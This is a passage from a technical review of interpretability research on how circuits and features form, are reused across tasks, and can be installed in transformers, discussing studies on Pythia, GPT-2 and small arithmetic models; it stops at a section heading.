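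Later experiments extended grokking to transformers that had to reason with stored facts, and suggested that the distribution of the training data matters more than its amount. These networks learned to compare two facts and to chain them, so that the answer to one question becomes the subject of the next. They could also compare facts that had never appeared in a training question of this kind, but they couldn't chain them. This is probably because chaining happens in sequence, and a network that stores a fact only in its early layers can't look it up in the later layers, where the second step takes place. A new circuit can therefore be unable to reuse an existing part it needs because that part is in the wrong layers.

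### Tracking thousands of features

The studies of heads and frequencies follow parts that researchers already knew how to recognise. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, followed features in bulk, using a crosscoder. This is a separate network that learns to describe the activations of many checkpoints with a single list of features. For an input *x* and a checkpoint *t*, it approximates the activations, apart from a constant term, as

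*f*₁(*x*) · *d*₁(*t*) + *f*₂(*x*) · *d*₂(*t*) + …

Here *f*₁(*x*) measures how active the first feature is, and most features are inactive for any given input. The direction *d*₁(*t*) can differ between checkpoints. If a checkpoint doesn't contain a feature, training the crosscoder pushes the length of the feature's direction at that checkpoint towards zero, so the length shows when a feature appears and how strong it becomes. To check this, Ge and colleagues trained probes for the same features and found that the probes made fewer errors at checkpoints where the feature's direction was longer.

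The study used 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. In the middle layers, some features existed from initialisation, weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered and then slowly faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000. In the first two layers of the smaller model, most features existed from initialisation. This fits Wentworth's view that random networks may contain very simple detectors but not complicated ones.

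Before step 1,000, the loss fell quickly although few new features had formed. The models were mainly learning how often each token occurs and which tokens follow which. Around step 1,000, most features also shifted to directions nearly at right angles to their old ones. A circuit that had learned to use an old direction would have lost its input. After that, the directions rotated only gradually, and most features lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. On this evidence, later circuits can build more reliably on parts that form after this shift than on parts from the first thousand steps.

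Complex features tended to peak later than simple ones, but the tendency was modest. Ge and colleagues had another language model rate 100 features for complexity, and the correlation between these ratings and the time of the peak was 0.31. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) describes a similar shift in Pythia, from features that respond to particular tokens towards more abstract ones, such as a detector for nouns formed from verbs. The shift continued after accuracy had stopped improving, while many low-level features faded.

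For one task, Ge and colleagues connected features to behaviour. To continue "The teachers near the desk" with "are", a model has to remember the plural noun and ignore "desk". Features for plural nouns appeared first, and features that recognise phrases such as "near the desk", or where they end, appeared later. Which of three phrase features was most important changed during training. Disabling a few tens of features was enough to disrupt performance at any checkpoint, so these features mattered to the answers. But disabling features at a checkpoint doesn't show whether the phrase features could have formed without the plural ones.

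In the larger model, Ge and colleagues also found previous-token features before induction features, which they consider consistent with the dependence between the two kinds of head. The dates from the heads themselves complicate this:

| Part of a Pythia model | When it appears | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | around step 1,000 | Yin and Steinhardt |
| Previous-token features | steps 1,000–5,000 | Ge and colleagues |
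| Function-vector heads | around step 16,000 | Yin and Steinhardt |
| Induction and context-sensitive features | mostly steps 10,000–100,000 | Ge and colleagues |

Induction heads appear about as early as previous-token features, and long before most induction features. The two studies probably measured different things. Yin and Steinhardt tested whether any head in the model follows repetitions of random tokens, while Ge and colleagues looked in one middle layer for features that respond to the second occurrence of a pattern in real text. Induction therefore appears either at the same time as the previous-token part it needs or much later, depending on the test.

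### What an order of appearance can prove

Timing can show that one part was not a precursor of another. If function-vector heads regularly formed before any induction heads existed, induction heads couldn't be their precursors. But a part that appears first didn't necessarily help the next one form. In Gissin and colleagues' model, chains with larger targets finish earlier, although no chain uses another. Simple features may come first in a language model for similar reasons, because they are useful on more of the text or require fewer weights to be coordinated.

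Repeating a training run with different random initial weights can show that the order in which skills appear is accidental. Small transformers trained on five-digit addition learn the digits of the answer in separate jumps, and the order of the jumps varies between runs. If a digit is sometimes learned first, learning it can't strictly depend on having learned the others. An order that never varies more strongly suggests that later skills depend on earlier ones, but differences in difficulty would also produce a fixed order.

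To show that one circuit depends on another, researchers have to intervene during training, as Singh and colleagues did with the second layer. For example, a researcher could suppress induction heads from step 1,000 onwards and check whether function-vector heads still form around step 16,000. If they did, they didn't need the induction heads. If they formed late or not at all, the researcher would still need to compare the result with a run that suppressed equally useful heads of another kind, because a model that predicts text badly may learn everything more slowly.

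## Circuits shared between tasks in trained models

Suppressing a head during training means training the model again, which takes a lot of compute for a large model. Finding the circuits for two tasks in an already trained model and checking whether they share components takes much less. If networks build new circuits from old ones, the circuits for related tasks should overlap a lot.

### Names and colours

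*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks in GPT2-Medium, a language model with 384 attention heads. In the name task, the model is given a sentence such as "Anna and Tom left the shop, and Tom gave the keys to" and has to complete it with the name that appears only once, "Anna". In the colour task, the prompt lists three objects of different colours, and the model has to answer a question about the colour of one of them.

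Merullo and colleagues found the circuits by path patching, a form of activation patching. Path patching replaces one attention head's output with its output on a slightly different prompt, and lets the change reach only selected later components. They started with the heads that directly affect the answer and worked backwards to the heads that feed them.

Both circuits begin by detecting a repetition and end by copying a word. In the name task, early heads respond to the second "Tom". Inhibition heads then steer the later mover heads away from "Tom", so the mover heads attend to "Anna" and copy it to the output. In the colour task, mostly the same early heads respond to the repeated object. Content-gatherer heads then pass the object's identity to the end of the prompt, where the mover heads use it to pick a colour. When Merullo and colleagues stopped three content gatherers from attending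 to the question, accuracy fell from about 50% to 35%, roughly the same as guessing among three colours. Blocking random heads in the same layers had no effect.

The two circuits share 25 heads. Four heads belong only to the name circuit: three inhibition heads and a negative mover head, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Three content gatherers belong only to the colour circuit. The overlap is 25 of 32 heads, or 78%. Random sets of 29 and 28 heads, drawn from the model's 384, would share about 2.1 on average (29 × 28 / 384).

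GPT2-Medium always answered the colour question with one of the three listed colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all three colours. Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the negative mover head to attend only to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes.

That figure overstates the repair, because the researchers supplied the information about which colours were wrong. Changing the negative mover head alone raised accuracy to 78.1% by lowering the scores of the wrong colours. Better evidence is that the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The inhibition heads can therefore control the mover heads in the colour task as they do in the name task.

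But the unmodified model doesn't use the inhibition heads well there. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the content gatherers, which sit in nearly the same layers, finish too late for the inhibition heads to use their output. The networks that couldn't chain facts stored only in their early layers had a similar problem.

### Shared neurons and shared abilities

Some string-editing operations contain others, as repeating a string means copying it twice, so researchers can compare how much the operations' circuits overlap with how their functions are related. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) trained a transformer with 58 million parameters on ten such operations. To find the circuit for each operation, they learned a mask that lets some neurons work normally and holds the others at their average activation. The training favoured masks that kept few neurons but preserved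 the model's output. On transformers compiled from hand-written programs, whose circuits are known, the method found every neuron in the circuits.

The copy circuit was the smallest, with 13% of the neurons. The repeat circuit could also copy strings, with 90% accuracy, but the copy circuit never repeated one correctly. This is what one would expect if repeating makes use of copying. The overlaps between the circuits tell a less tidy story:

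| Circuit | Share of all neurons | Share of the copy circuit's neurons it contains | Accuracy when copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo (doubles the last symbol) | 15% | 56% | 83% |
| Repeat | 20% | 42% | 90% |
| Reverse | 16% | 57% | 0% |
| Swap (exchanges the first and last symbols) | 16% | 54% | 65% |
| Shift (moves the first symbol to the end) | 16% | 55% | 16% |

The repeat circuit copies best, although it contains the fewest of the copy circuit's neurons. The reverse circuit contains the most and can't copy at all, so the number of neurons two circuits share is a poor guide to whether one can perform the other's task.

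If the circuits were random sets of neurons, the overlaps in the third column would be expected to match the values in the second. They are two to four times as large. Part of the excess may arise only because the circuits use neurons in the same parts of the network. If two circuits each used 16% of a network's neurons, all in the same half, each would contain 32% of the other by chance. The copy circuit is also concentrated. In most decoder layers, it keeps 17% to 42% of the neurons that bring in information from the encoder, but at most 3% of the others.

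Mondorf and colleagues also combined pairs of circuits by keeping every neuron that belonged to either one. The repeat circuit echoed strings with 6% accuracy and the reverse circuit with 0%, but the combined circuit reached 78%. Accuracy at reversing, however, fell from 96% to 10%. Combining the swap and reverse circuits raised accuracy at shifting to 33%, compared with 7% and 0% for the separate circuits.

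The union of the repeat and reverse circuits may work because it restores enough of the echo circuit, rather than because two skills combine into a third. The repeat circuit already contains half of the echo circuit's neurons, and the reverse circuit contains 46%. Adding the same number of random neurons to the repeat circuit would help to tell whether the reverse circuit contributes anything specific. The researchers combined the circuits themselves, so the result isn't evidence that training built the echo circuit by combining them.

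The evidence is similarly mixed for addition in a larger model, the two-billion-parameter Gemma-2-2B. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divided addition problems into 64 types by the number of digits in each operand. For each type, Sun ranked more than 79,000 connections in the model by how much disabling them affected the answer, then correlated the rankings between types.

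With a correlation of 0.4 as the threshold for similarity, all 64 types formed one group, which Sun takes as evidence of a common set of components. However, one group requires only a chain of similar types, so types at opposite ends of the chain may have less in common. At a threshold of 0.6, the types split into about five families. Problems with a longer first number used the connections differently from problems with a longer second number, and swapping the two numbers could change accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. A model may therefore share many components between problems without applying one general procedure to all of them.

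### Networks that learned addition twice

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trained networks to compute two sums, *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, both modulo 100. Each sum had its own input and output neurons, so a network could either use one adding circuit for both or learn addition twice.

After training, Csordás and colleagues froze the weights and learned a mask for each sum, with a penalty for every weight the mask kept. They then removed all the weights that the first sum needed and found that the networks had learned addition twice. An ordinary feedforward network still got the second sum right 94% of the time. A recurrent network, which could have processed the pairs one after the other, got it right almost every time.

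In another test, addition and multiplication used the same inputs and outputs. The masks for the two operations overlapped most in the first and last layers. Csordás and colleagues concluded that sharing depends more on where information enters and leaves than on whether the computation is the same.

The researchers also tested whether training builds on parts that already work. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with scrambled pixels, then the same digits scrambled differently, and so on. After each task, they froze the weights in use and reset the rest to random values. They never froze the first layer, so the network could solve each new task by learning to unscramble the images there and reusing the later layers.

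Training mostly used new weights until few were left. Tasks shared much more in the later layers when the researchers made new masks favour the old weights from the start. The frozen layers were guaranteed to be present and suited the new task, but training made little use of them without this bias.

Csordás and colleagues' explanation is that a network has to route new information to the old part and convert it into a form that part can use, and the same weights have to do both. This fits the earlier account of gradients. The frozen layers are strong links, but they carry the wrong signal until the first layer has learned to unscramble the images.

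Transformers avoid some of this difficulty because they apply the same weights at every position in the text, and attention heads can move information between positions. In GPT2-Medium, names and colours also pass through the same embedding and output layers, and the string-editing operations likewise shared their inputs and outputs. Csordás and colleagues' conclusion suggests that circuits should overlap in both cases, so the later results don't contradict it. The two groups also measured different things, since Csordás and colleagues masked weights and Mondorf and colleagues masked neurons, and two circuits can use the same neuron with different weights.

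Transformers do not always learn reusable rules either. Csordás and colleagues trained one to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. They then learned masks that kept only the weights needed for restricted sets of examples, including one in which "jump" appeared only by itself. The remaining weights did much worse on combinations missing from those examples, although the full network had handled them. Some weights apparently served only particular combinations, rather than being part of one rule that applied to all of them.

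### Shared parts that serve almost everything

Two tasks may share heads only because many tasks use those heads. To check this, Merullo and colleagues compared the name and colour circuits with the circuits for two unrelated tasks, predicting a plausible end year for an event and naming a country's capital. As a percentage of the smaller circuit's components, the end-year circuit's overlap was 17% with the name circuit and 22% with the colour circuit, and the capitals circuit's overlap was 25% with each. By the same measure, the name and colour circuits share 25 of the colour circuit's 28 heads, or 89%.

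Together, the unrelated circuits contain seven of those 25 heads, of which three are induction heads and four are mover heads. General-purpose heads therefore account for some of the overlap but probably not most of it, although circuits for more tasks might include more of the 25. Merullo and colleagues picked the colour task because its strategy looked similar to the name task's, so 78% isn't a typical figure for two arbitrary tasks.

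The overlap also shrank in larger models. The two tasks shared five of the ten heads that most affected their answers in GPT2-Large, and none in GPT2-XL. Five of the name-task heads in GPT2-XL still behaved similarly on the colour task, but other heads affected the answer more. Larger models have more heads that can do the same job, so they may develop separate copies of a mechanism, as the networks with two adding circuits did.

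A common answer format can create overlap too. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found that heads selected on a symbolic task also affected an ordinary-language version of it. Both versions required a yes or no, so the overlap could reflect shared reasoning or shared processing of the answer. The string-editing study has a related problem. On a scale from 0 to 1, the copy circuit's similarity to the full model on swapping was 0.64 over whole strings, but only 0.01 at positions where copying and swapping require different symbols.

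### How reliable are the circuits?

An overlap is only as reliable as the two circuits behind it. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) proposes three strict tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit alone and the full model should each outperform the other on about half of the examples.
- Independence: after the circuit's removal, the performance of what remains should have no statistical relationship to the full model's performance.
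- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path added to it.

Two circuits compiled from programs passed all three tests. An induction circuit from a small transformer failed only the equivalence test, and a circuit for completing Python documentation passed only the minimality test. The name circuit and the end-year circuit, both from GPT2-Small, failed all three.

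The paper also uses two easier tests that compare a circuit with random ones. The sufficiency test counts how many of 100 random circuits reproduce the full model's output less well than the candidate circuit. The candidate must beat at least 96 of them to show, at the 5% significance level, that it beats more than 90% of such circuits. The name and end-year circuits did well on this test, even against random circuits 90% as large as the whole model. They include parts of the model that matter for their tasks, but don't identify exactly which parts are involved.

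The other easy test is whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one. The outcome can depend on how researchers disable components. In the name and end-year tasks, replacing the circuit's activations with those from another prompt did more damage than replacing the whole model's activations. This odd result disappeared when the researchers set the activations to zero instead.

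Because the circuits' boundaries are imprecise, the measured overlap between two circuits may differ from the overlap between the connections they need. The end-year circuit worked equally well without about half of its connections, and the name circuit without about a fifth. Suppose two circuits have 100 connections each and share 50, but each needs only 50. The overlap between the needed connections could be anywhere from zero, if none of them are shared, to 100%, if all of them are.

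Mondorf and colleagues likewise found notably different neurons when they set the disabled ones to zero instead of to their averages. The prompts also affect which circuit is found. According to *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Nainani and colleagues (2024) found that variants of the name task used the original circuit with additional connections. If two searches for the same task's circuit agree on only 60% of the components, a 50% overlap between different tasks is close to the highest one could expect.

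### Interpretable features in random networks

Researchers can also look for shared features instead of shared heads, often with a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder works like a crosscoder but describes one model instead of many checkpoints. The directions it finds often seem to have a clear meaning, which makes them attractive candidates for reusable parts.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature from passages that activated it, then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones that activated the feature. In the larger models, features from trained and random networks scored similarly on this test.

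Scores fell almost to the level of guessing only in a control that gave a token a new random embedding each time it occurred. This suggests that a feature can score well just by responding to a particular token, which any network can do if the token always has the same embedding. Features from random networks were mostly specific to one or a few tokens and stayed that way in deeper layers, while those from trained networks became less tied to single tokens with depth. Heap and colleagues therefore leave open the possibility that sparse autoencoders find something of interest in trained models, but argue that a high average score doesn't prove it.

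The autoencoder itself can also create apparent structure. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used trained language models but fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values or kept them close to those values. Interpretability scores fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. On a test that uses features to change the model's output, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 and the normal ones 0.72. In artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features while accounting for 71% of the variation.

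If two circuits share a feature that seems to mean "blue", training may not have built that feature for either of them. The feature may only pass on the identity of the input token, or it may be a direction that was convenient for the autoencoder to use. The same caution applies to Ge and colleagues' finding that many early-layer features exist before training.

### Baselines for a claim of reuse

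Each of these problems calls for a different comparison:

| Other explanation for the overlap | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|
| Large circuits overlap by chance | Random circuits with the same number of components in each layer |
| The shared parts serve nearly every task | Circuits for unrelated tasks, some with the same answer format |
| The search gives unstable results | Repeated searches on one task with different prompts and ablation methods |
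| The features come from the input or the architecture | The same analysis on a network with random weights |
| The parts do different jobs in the two tasks | Interventions on the shared parts in both tasks, compared with equally large changes to random parts |

An overlap that holds up in all these comparisons still doesn't establish which use came first. GPT2-Medium learned both tasks by predicting text. Its mover heads may have learned to copy words in general before either circuit was complete, or the name circuit may have formed first and the colour circuit may have reused its heads later. Either history could produce the same 25 shared heads, so distinguishing them would again require checkpoints and an intervention during training.

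## Putting a known part into a network and training around it

Researchers who install a part themselves know what it did and that it was there before training. They can also train one network with the part and one without it and compare the results.

A network trained around a known part may learn the same circuit faster, learn a different circuit that solves the task by another method, or end up worse, for example because the part occupies heads that the network needed for something else. Only a different circuit is clear evidence that the part steered what the network learned, and finding one requires looking inside networks trained with and without the part.

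### Supplying an induction circuit piece by piece

Before their work on temporary strategies, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues trained a similar network on a simpler task in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024). Each sequence again showed two labelled images and a third one to label, but the labels were random in every sequence, so memorising them was useless. The network again had two layers of eight attention heads. Its accuracy stayed on a long plateau while it guessed between the two labels in the sequence, then rose to 99.99% when an induction circuit formed.

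The researchers repeated the training with parts of this circuit clamped. At every training step, they overwrote some activations with the values that a perfect part would produce, and gradient descent trained the rest of the network. They divided the circuit into three parts. The previous-token part is in the first layer. The other two are in the second layer, where the induction head finds the right label (matching) and passes it to the output (copying).

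| Supplied throughout training | Left to learn | What the loss did |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Long plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token, in one head | Everything else | Almost the same |
| The whole previous-token step | Matching and copying | A drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | The previous-token step and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
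| The previous-token step and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth decline |
| The previous-token step and matching | Copying | Smooth decline from the start |

This is how multiplied links behave. Three weak links slow one another's learning, but the network learns a single missing link quickly. Singh and colleagues reproduced the pattern with a model of three lists of numbers whose product must match a target. Fixing one list at its final value shortened the plateau, and fixing two removed it. The main results held for five different sets of starting weights.

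Clamping also gave a different result from the usual analysis of checkpoints. When the researchers inserted a perfect matching step into checkpoints of an ordinary run, the loss still dropped suddenly, which made copying look hard to learn. In the clamped run, copying improved smoothly from the start. In the ordinary run, copying probably received little gradient until matching worked, and inserting a perfect matching step afterwards can't undo that delay.

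The gain from supplying the previous-token step is probably somewhat overstated, because the clamp also gave the network a cleaner signal than its own first layer would have provided. Normally, the first layer adds its record of the previous token to whatever the position already contains, and the second layer has to pick the record out of the mixture. The clamp supplied the record separately from the position's other contents.

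How much training time a built-in part saves also depends on the data. Matching took longer to learn when there were more classes of character, but copying did not. More labels made copying much slower to learn, without the same effect on matching. Installing a copying mechanism should therefore save the most time when there are many labels.

The runs in the table provide little evidence about whether a built-in part can steer a network to a different method. The clamps supplied pieces of the circuit that the network builds anyway, so they could speed up training but were unlikely to change the method it learned.

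Olsson and colleagues had supplied the previous-token step through the architecture instead, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. An attention head chooses where to attend by comparing a query from the current position with a key at each earlier one. In their "smeared key" design, the key *k* at position *j* becomes a mixture of that position's key and the one before it:

*k*′(*j*) = *s* · *k*(*j*) + (1 − *s*) · *k*(*j* − 1)

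Each head learns its own *s* between 0 and 1, and all the other weights train as usual. A head with a low *s* can find the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token without help from a previous-token head. With this change, models with two or more layers went through the sudden improvement in in-context learning earlier than ordinary transformers of the same depth. One-layer models also went through it, though they ordinarily don't.

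In the deeper models, the smeared key makes the circuit form sooner. In a one-layer transformer, it makes the circuit possible at all, which is unsurprising because there is no earlier layer in which to put a previous-token head. This differs from making a network favor one of two circuits that it could already have learned.

### Where a part sends its output

Singh and colleagues clamped activations because copying weights gave erratic results. They first trained three networks, each from a different set of random starting weights, and all three developed previous-token heads. They then froze each network's trained first layer in turn and trained a new second layer on top of it. The new second layer always started from the first network's original random weights.

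The second layer learned much faster on the first layer from its own network than on either of the other two. All three first layers were adequate for the task, but each wrote its results in different directions of the activation space, and the second layer's starting weights already favoured some directions over others. The first layer from the same network had presumably adapted to those weights during its original run.

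This result is awkward for anyone who wants to steer a network, because a correct part can still help little if the rest of the network doesn't yet read the place where the part writes. Csordás and colleagues gave a similar reason why their networks didn't use frozen layers that suited a new task. A builder could try to deal with this by also installing the outgoing connections, or by writing the result into directions that later layers already use, but both require knowing more in advance than the part itself.

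A built-in part can also slow learning. Forcing one first-layer head to attend to the previous token made little difference to learning, but forcing all eight slowed it severely. In the ordinary trained network, only three of the eight were previous-token heads. When the researchers removed the output of those three but kept the second layer's attention unchanged, accuracy stayed at 99.85%. When they did the same to the other five, it fell to 34.27%. Those five heads were helping the second layer copy labels. Forcing all eight to attend to the previous token probably prevented this, although Singh and colleagues didn't investigate the cause further.

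### A head that looks at the wrong answer

A small experiment in an appendix of the same study comes closer to steering than anything in its main text. The researchers clamped the attention of a single second-layer head and left the other seven free. The clamp's strength is the share of attention on the correct label minus the share on the wrong one, so a strength of 0.4 means 70% on the correct label and 30% on the wrong one.

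At full strength, the head always found the correct label, and the network only had to learn to copy it. At zero strength, the head divided its attention equally, so it gave no information about the answer. The network built the usual circuit from its other heads instead, after the usual plateau.

At a strength of −1, the clamped head attended only to the wrong label. This is as informative as attending to the right one, since there are only two labels in the sequence. The network again learned smoothly, but by a different method. It copied both labels towards the output and then subtracted the one that the clamped head had found. It used the clamped head even though it had seven free heads with which it could have built an ordinary induction circuit.

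The algorithm changed while success stayed equal, and the head with a strength of zero provides a rare control. It was as large as the other heads and clamped for just as long, but it was useless and changed nothing. So the new algorithm came from the information in the installed head.

Without any clamp, this subtracting circuit sometimes appeared in networks trained with only two possible labels. Singh and colleagues suspect that it doesn't appear with more labels because half-formed versions of it work badly for some pairs of labels, so gradient descent can't build it in small steps. If so, the clamp let training reach a solution that the network could already represent. Installed parts may therefore steer training most effectively towards circuits whose early stages don't reduce the loss, as the rough estimate for the product of four inputs suggested.

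The experiment also doesn't show whether training would have kept the clamped behaviour, because the clamp stayed on for the whole run and the head could not drift towards normal behaviour.

### Inherited embeddings

A less artificial way to install a part is to take it from another trained network. Researchers have done this with the embeddings in arithmetic tasks.

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) concerns ordinary addition, but the mechanism is related to the circles in modular addition. Language models trained on text represent a number partly through waves of different lengths. Long waves give its approximate size, and short ones give properties such as whether it is odd or even. The feed-forward layers mostly use the long waves to estimate the size of the answer, and the attention layers mostly use the short ones. If the estimate leaves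 107 and 108 as candidates, knowing that the answer is even identifies it as 108.

Models that learned addition from scratch used only the long waves and were less accurate. A model with pretrained embeddings and otherwise random weights recovered the lost accuracy. The embeddings seem to have changed what the network could learn from the same sums, because they supply the short waves that the models trained from scratch lacked.

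But embeddings from a large language model differ from random ones in many ways besides the waves; for example, they may be better scaled. Shuffling them among the numbers, so that 17 gets the embedding of 42, would keep their overall statistics but destroy the arithmetic in them. If the shuffled embeddings helped nearly as much, the waves would not be the reason the original embeddings help.

*Let Me Grok for You* (2025) uses inherited embeddings to avoid the delay in grokking. A small model first trains on the same task until it answers some new examples correctly, though not all. A larger model then starts with its embeddings in the form

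*E* = *A* · *B*

where *A* comes from the small model and *B* translates its short embeddings into the longer ones that the large model needs. The larger model then skips the stage in which it only memorises, and it goes on to answer new examples correctly without the long wait, even though the small model never did so reliably.

This is mainly a gain in speed. The transferred embeddings probably also influence the circuit, because Ding and colleagues found that strengthening one frequency in the starting embedding largely decides whether its circle survives. If a small model had settled on three circles, the model that receives its embeddings might form the same three. Researchers could check this by comparing the circles in both models.

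The product form complicates the comparison because it also restricts the large model's embeddings. If the small model uses eight numbers per token and the large one uses 128, all the large model's embeddings lie in an eight-dimensional subspace. This leaves less room for memorising and might shorten the delay by itself. A random *A* of the same shape would impose the same restriction without carrying over anything the small model learned.

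### An addition model inside a larger one

Embeddings are only the first layer of a network. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, installed a complete working mechanism. They first trained small transformers to add whole numbers, worked out the method the models used, and tested it on rare cases such as 55555 + 44445, where a carry runs through every column. The model writes its answer from left to right, so it has to account for that carry before it produces the first digit. It does this by sorting each pair of digits into one of three cases: the pair certainly produces a carry, it certainly doesn't, or it sums to 9, so whether it carries depends on the column to its right.

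They copied the weights of such a model into the first two layers and first three heads of a larger, otherwise random network. Then they trained the network on a mixture of 80% subtraction and 20% addition. They didn't freeze any weights in the main experiment.

To see what the result used, they disabled one node at a time, where a node is one attention head or feed-forward layer at one position in the text. In the model they describe in detail, 96 nodes mattered for at least one type of question, and 48 of these came from the addition model. Quirke and colleagues give the totals and the numbers for the inserted nodes, from which those for the other 48 follow by subtraction:

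| Type of question | Inserted nodes that mattered | Other nodes that mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 42 of 48 (88%) | 19 of 48 (40%) |
| Subtraction with a positive answer | 40 of 48 (83%) | 30 of 48 (63%) |
| Subtraction with a negative answer | 29 of 48 (60%) | 24 of 48 (50%) |

The 83% figure shows extensive reuse in one sense, because nodes that had added pairs of digits now also subtracted them, and subtraction depended on them. But nearly two thirds of the other nodes also mattered for subtraction. The inserted nodes were much more likely than the others to matter for addition, the task they could already do, but the difference was smaller for subtraction. Some of that smaller difference may come from their location, since they are in the first layers and all later computation depends on those layers.

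A later version of the paper includes the more important comparison, with networks that learned both operations from scratch. These networks also developed nodes that both add and subtract. The two operations need similar lookups on pairs of digits, so training combines them whether or not the network starts with an addition circuit. This supports composition much more than steering.

The installed model did not clearly help either. The table gives wrong answers per million for networks with three layers of four heads, with one network per cell.

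| Digits | From scratch: addition / subtraction errors | With installed model: addition / subtraction errors |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 / 0 (40,000 steps) | 0 / 0 (40,000 steps) |
| 7 | 2 / 6 (50,000 steps) | 4 / 1 (50,000 steps) |
| 8 | 0 / 7 (60,000 steps) | 50 / 1,196 (70,000 steps) |
| 9 | 1 / 33 (60,000 steps) | 1 / 4 (70,000 steps) |
| 11 | 0 / 13 (80,000 steps) | 11,066 / 1,120 (75,000 steps) |

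In the last row, the network that began with an addition model got more than 1% of its additions wrong. This is surprising, but it is weak evidence because results vary widely between runs. Two six-digit networks that learned only subtraction, with identical settings apart from the random seed, made 2 and 3,889 errors per million. The step counts were also chosen in advance, so they don't show how soon each network became accurate. The table does rule out a large and dependable advantage from starting with an addition model.

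Quirke and colleagues also tried to preserve the inserted part by copying its original weights back every 100 steps. When they restored only the useful attention heads, a six-digit network made 3 addition errors and 8 subtraction errors per million. When they also restored the useful feed-forward layers, another network made 17 addition errors and 3,120 subtraction errors per million. The second network had three heads per layer instead of four, and they ran each setup only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The extra subtraction errors would make sense if learning subtraction requires changing the feed-forward layers, which combine the carries, and the repeated restoration kept undoing those changes.

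Quirke and colleagues wanted a larger network that is easier to check because its builder already understands half of it. An installed part can be worthwhile for that purpose even if it saves no training.

### Brackets before English

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, installed a skill by training rather than by copying weights. They trained language models briefly on strings of brackets, then on English, with all the weights free to change in both stages. This is less exact than inserting a verified circuit, because nobody specified what the bracket training would build, but the experiment has the best controls in this group.

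The most useful strings contained many kinds of bracket. Every bracket had to close, but the pairs could cross, as in ([{])}. To predict such strings, a model has to track which brackets are still open, much as a reader of English has to remember a subject until its verb arrives.

A Pythia model with 160 million parameters trained on English for 10,000 steps, or about 665 million tokens. It reached a lower loss on English when it first trained on crossing brackets for 500 steps than when it started from random weights. A model with one billion parameters that trained on brackets first needed 1.10 billion tokens, brackets included, to reach the loss that the ordinary version reached after 1.63 billion. That is 33% fewer tokens, and each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of English.

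The comparison runs exclude several dull explanations:

- Random strings of binary digits or integers made the later loss on English worse than no preparation at all, so not every kind of earlier training helps.
- An extra 500 steps of English, drawn from text outside the main training set, helped less than the brackets. The gain therefore didn't come only from more training or from restarting the learning-rate schedule.
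- Strings with the same frequencies of single brackets, pairs or triples, but without the rule that every bracket must close, also did worse than the real ones. The closer their statistics were to the real strings, the better they did.

To find out whether the model used the same attention heads for English as for brackets, Hu and colleagues searched it at the end of the bracket stage for the half of its heads that mattered most for brackets. After the English stage, they kept only those heads active and replaced each remaining head's output with its average. The model predicted English better with these heads than with random halves, and much better than with the half that had been unimportant for brackets. It still did worse than the full model, so it needed other heads for English too.

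This meets two of the conditions for reuse, since the heads existed first and performance on English depends on them. It is less clear whether they still serve a similar function. Training may have strengthened these heads early and then changed their function, in which case their importance would show only that strong heads tend to stay important. Tracking what individual heads attend to across the two stages would help show whether their function changed.

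Results from another of the languages, the copying language, make a simple account of useful parts less plausible. Each string in this language is a sequence followed by its repetition, as in 123123. Continuing the repetition is exactly what an induction head does, and induction heads are useful in English. Yet training on this language first did not lower the loss on English at any of the durations Hu and colleagues tried. They attribute this to the language's lack of nested structure, and they point to theoretical results suggesting that transformers don't learn to copy in a way that extends reliably to longer strings. If that is right, the model may have learned a poor substitute for an induction head. Or it may have learned good induction heads but gained nothing from having them sooner, because training on English produces them early anyway.

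Some of the evidence suggests that the brackets changed what the model was good at, as well as speeding up its learning. Hu and colleagues tested grammar with pairs of sentences such as "Only Bill would ever complain" and the ungrammatical "Even Bill would ever complain", and counted how often the model gave the first a higher probability. Extra English did not improve this score, whereas all four formal languages did, including the copying language, which had not lowered the loss. On some types of grammar, the model trained on brackets did worse than the one without them. But these models saw only a small fraction of the text that Pythia models normally train on, and the differences might fade with more.

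As preparation got longer, the benefit of a helpful language rose to a peak and then declined. For crossing brackets, the shortest duration tested, 500 steps, worked best. A model that trains too long on brackets presumably adapts its weights to them so closely that training on English has to undo some of the changes.

### A useful pattern that arrives too early

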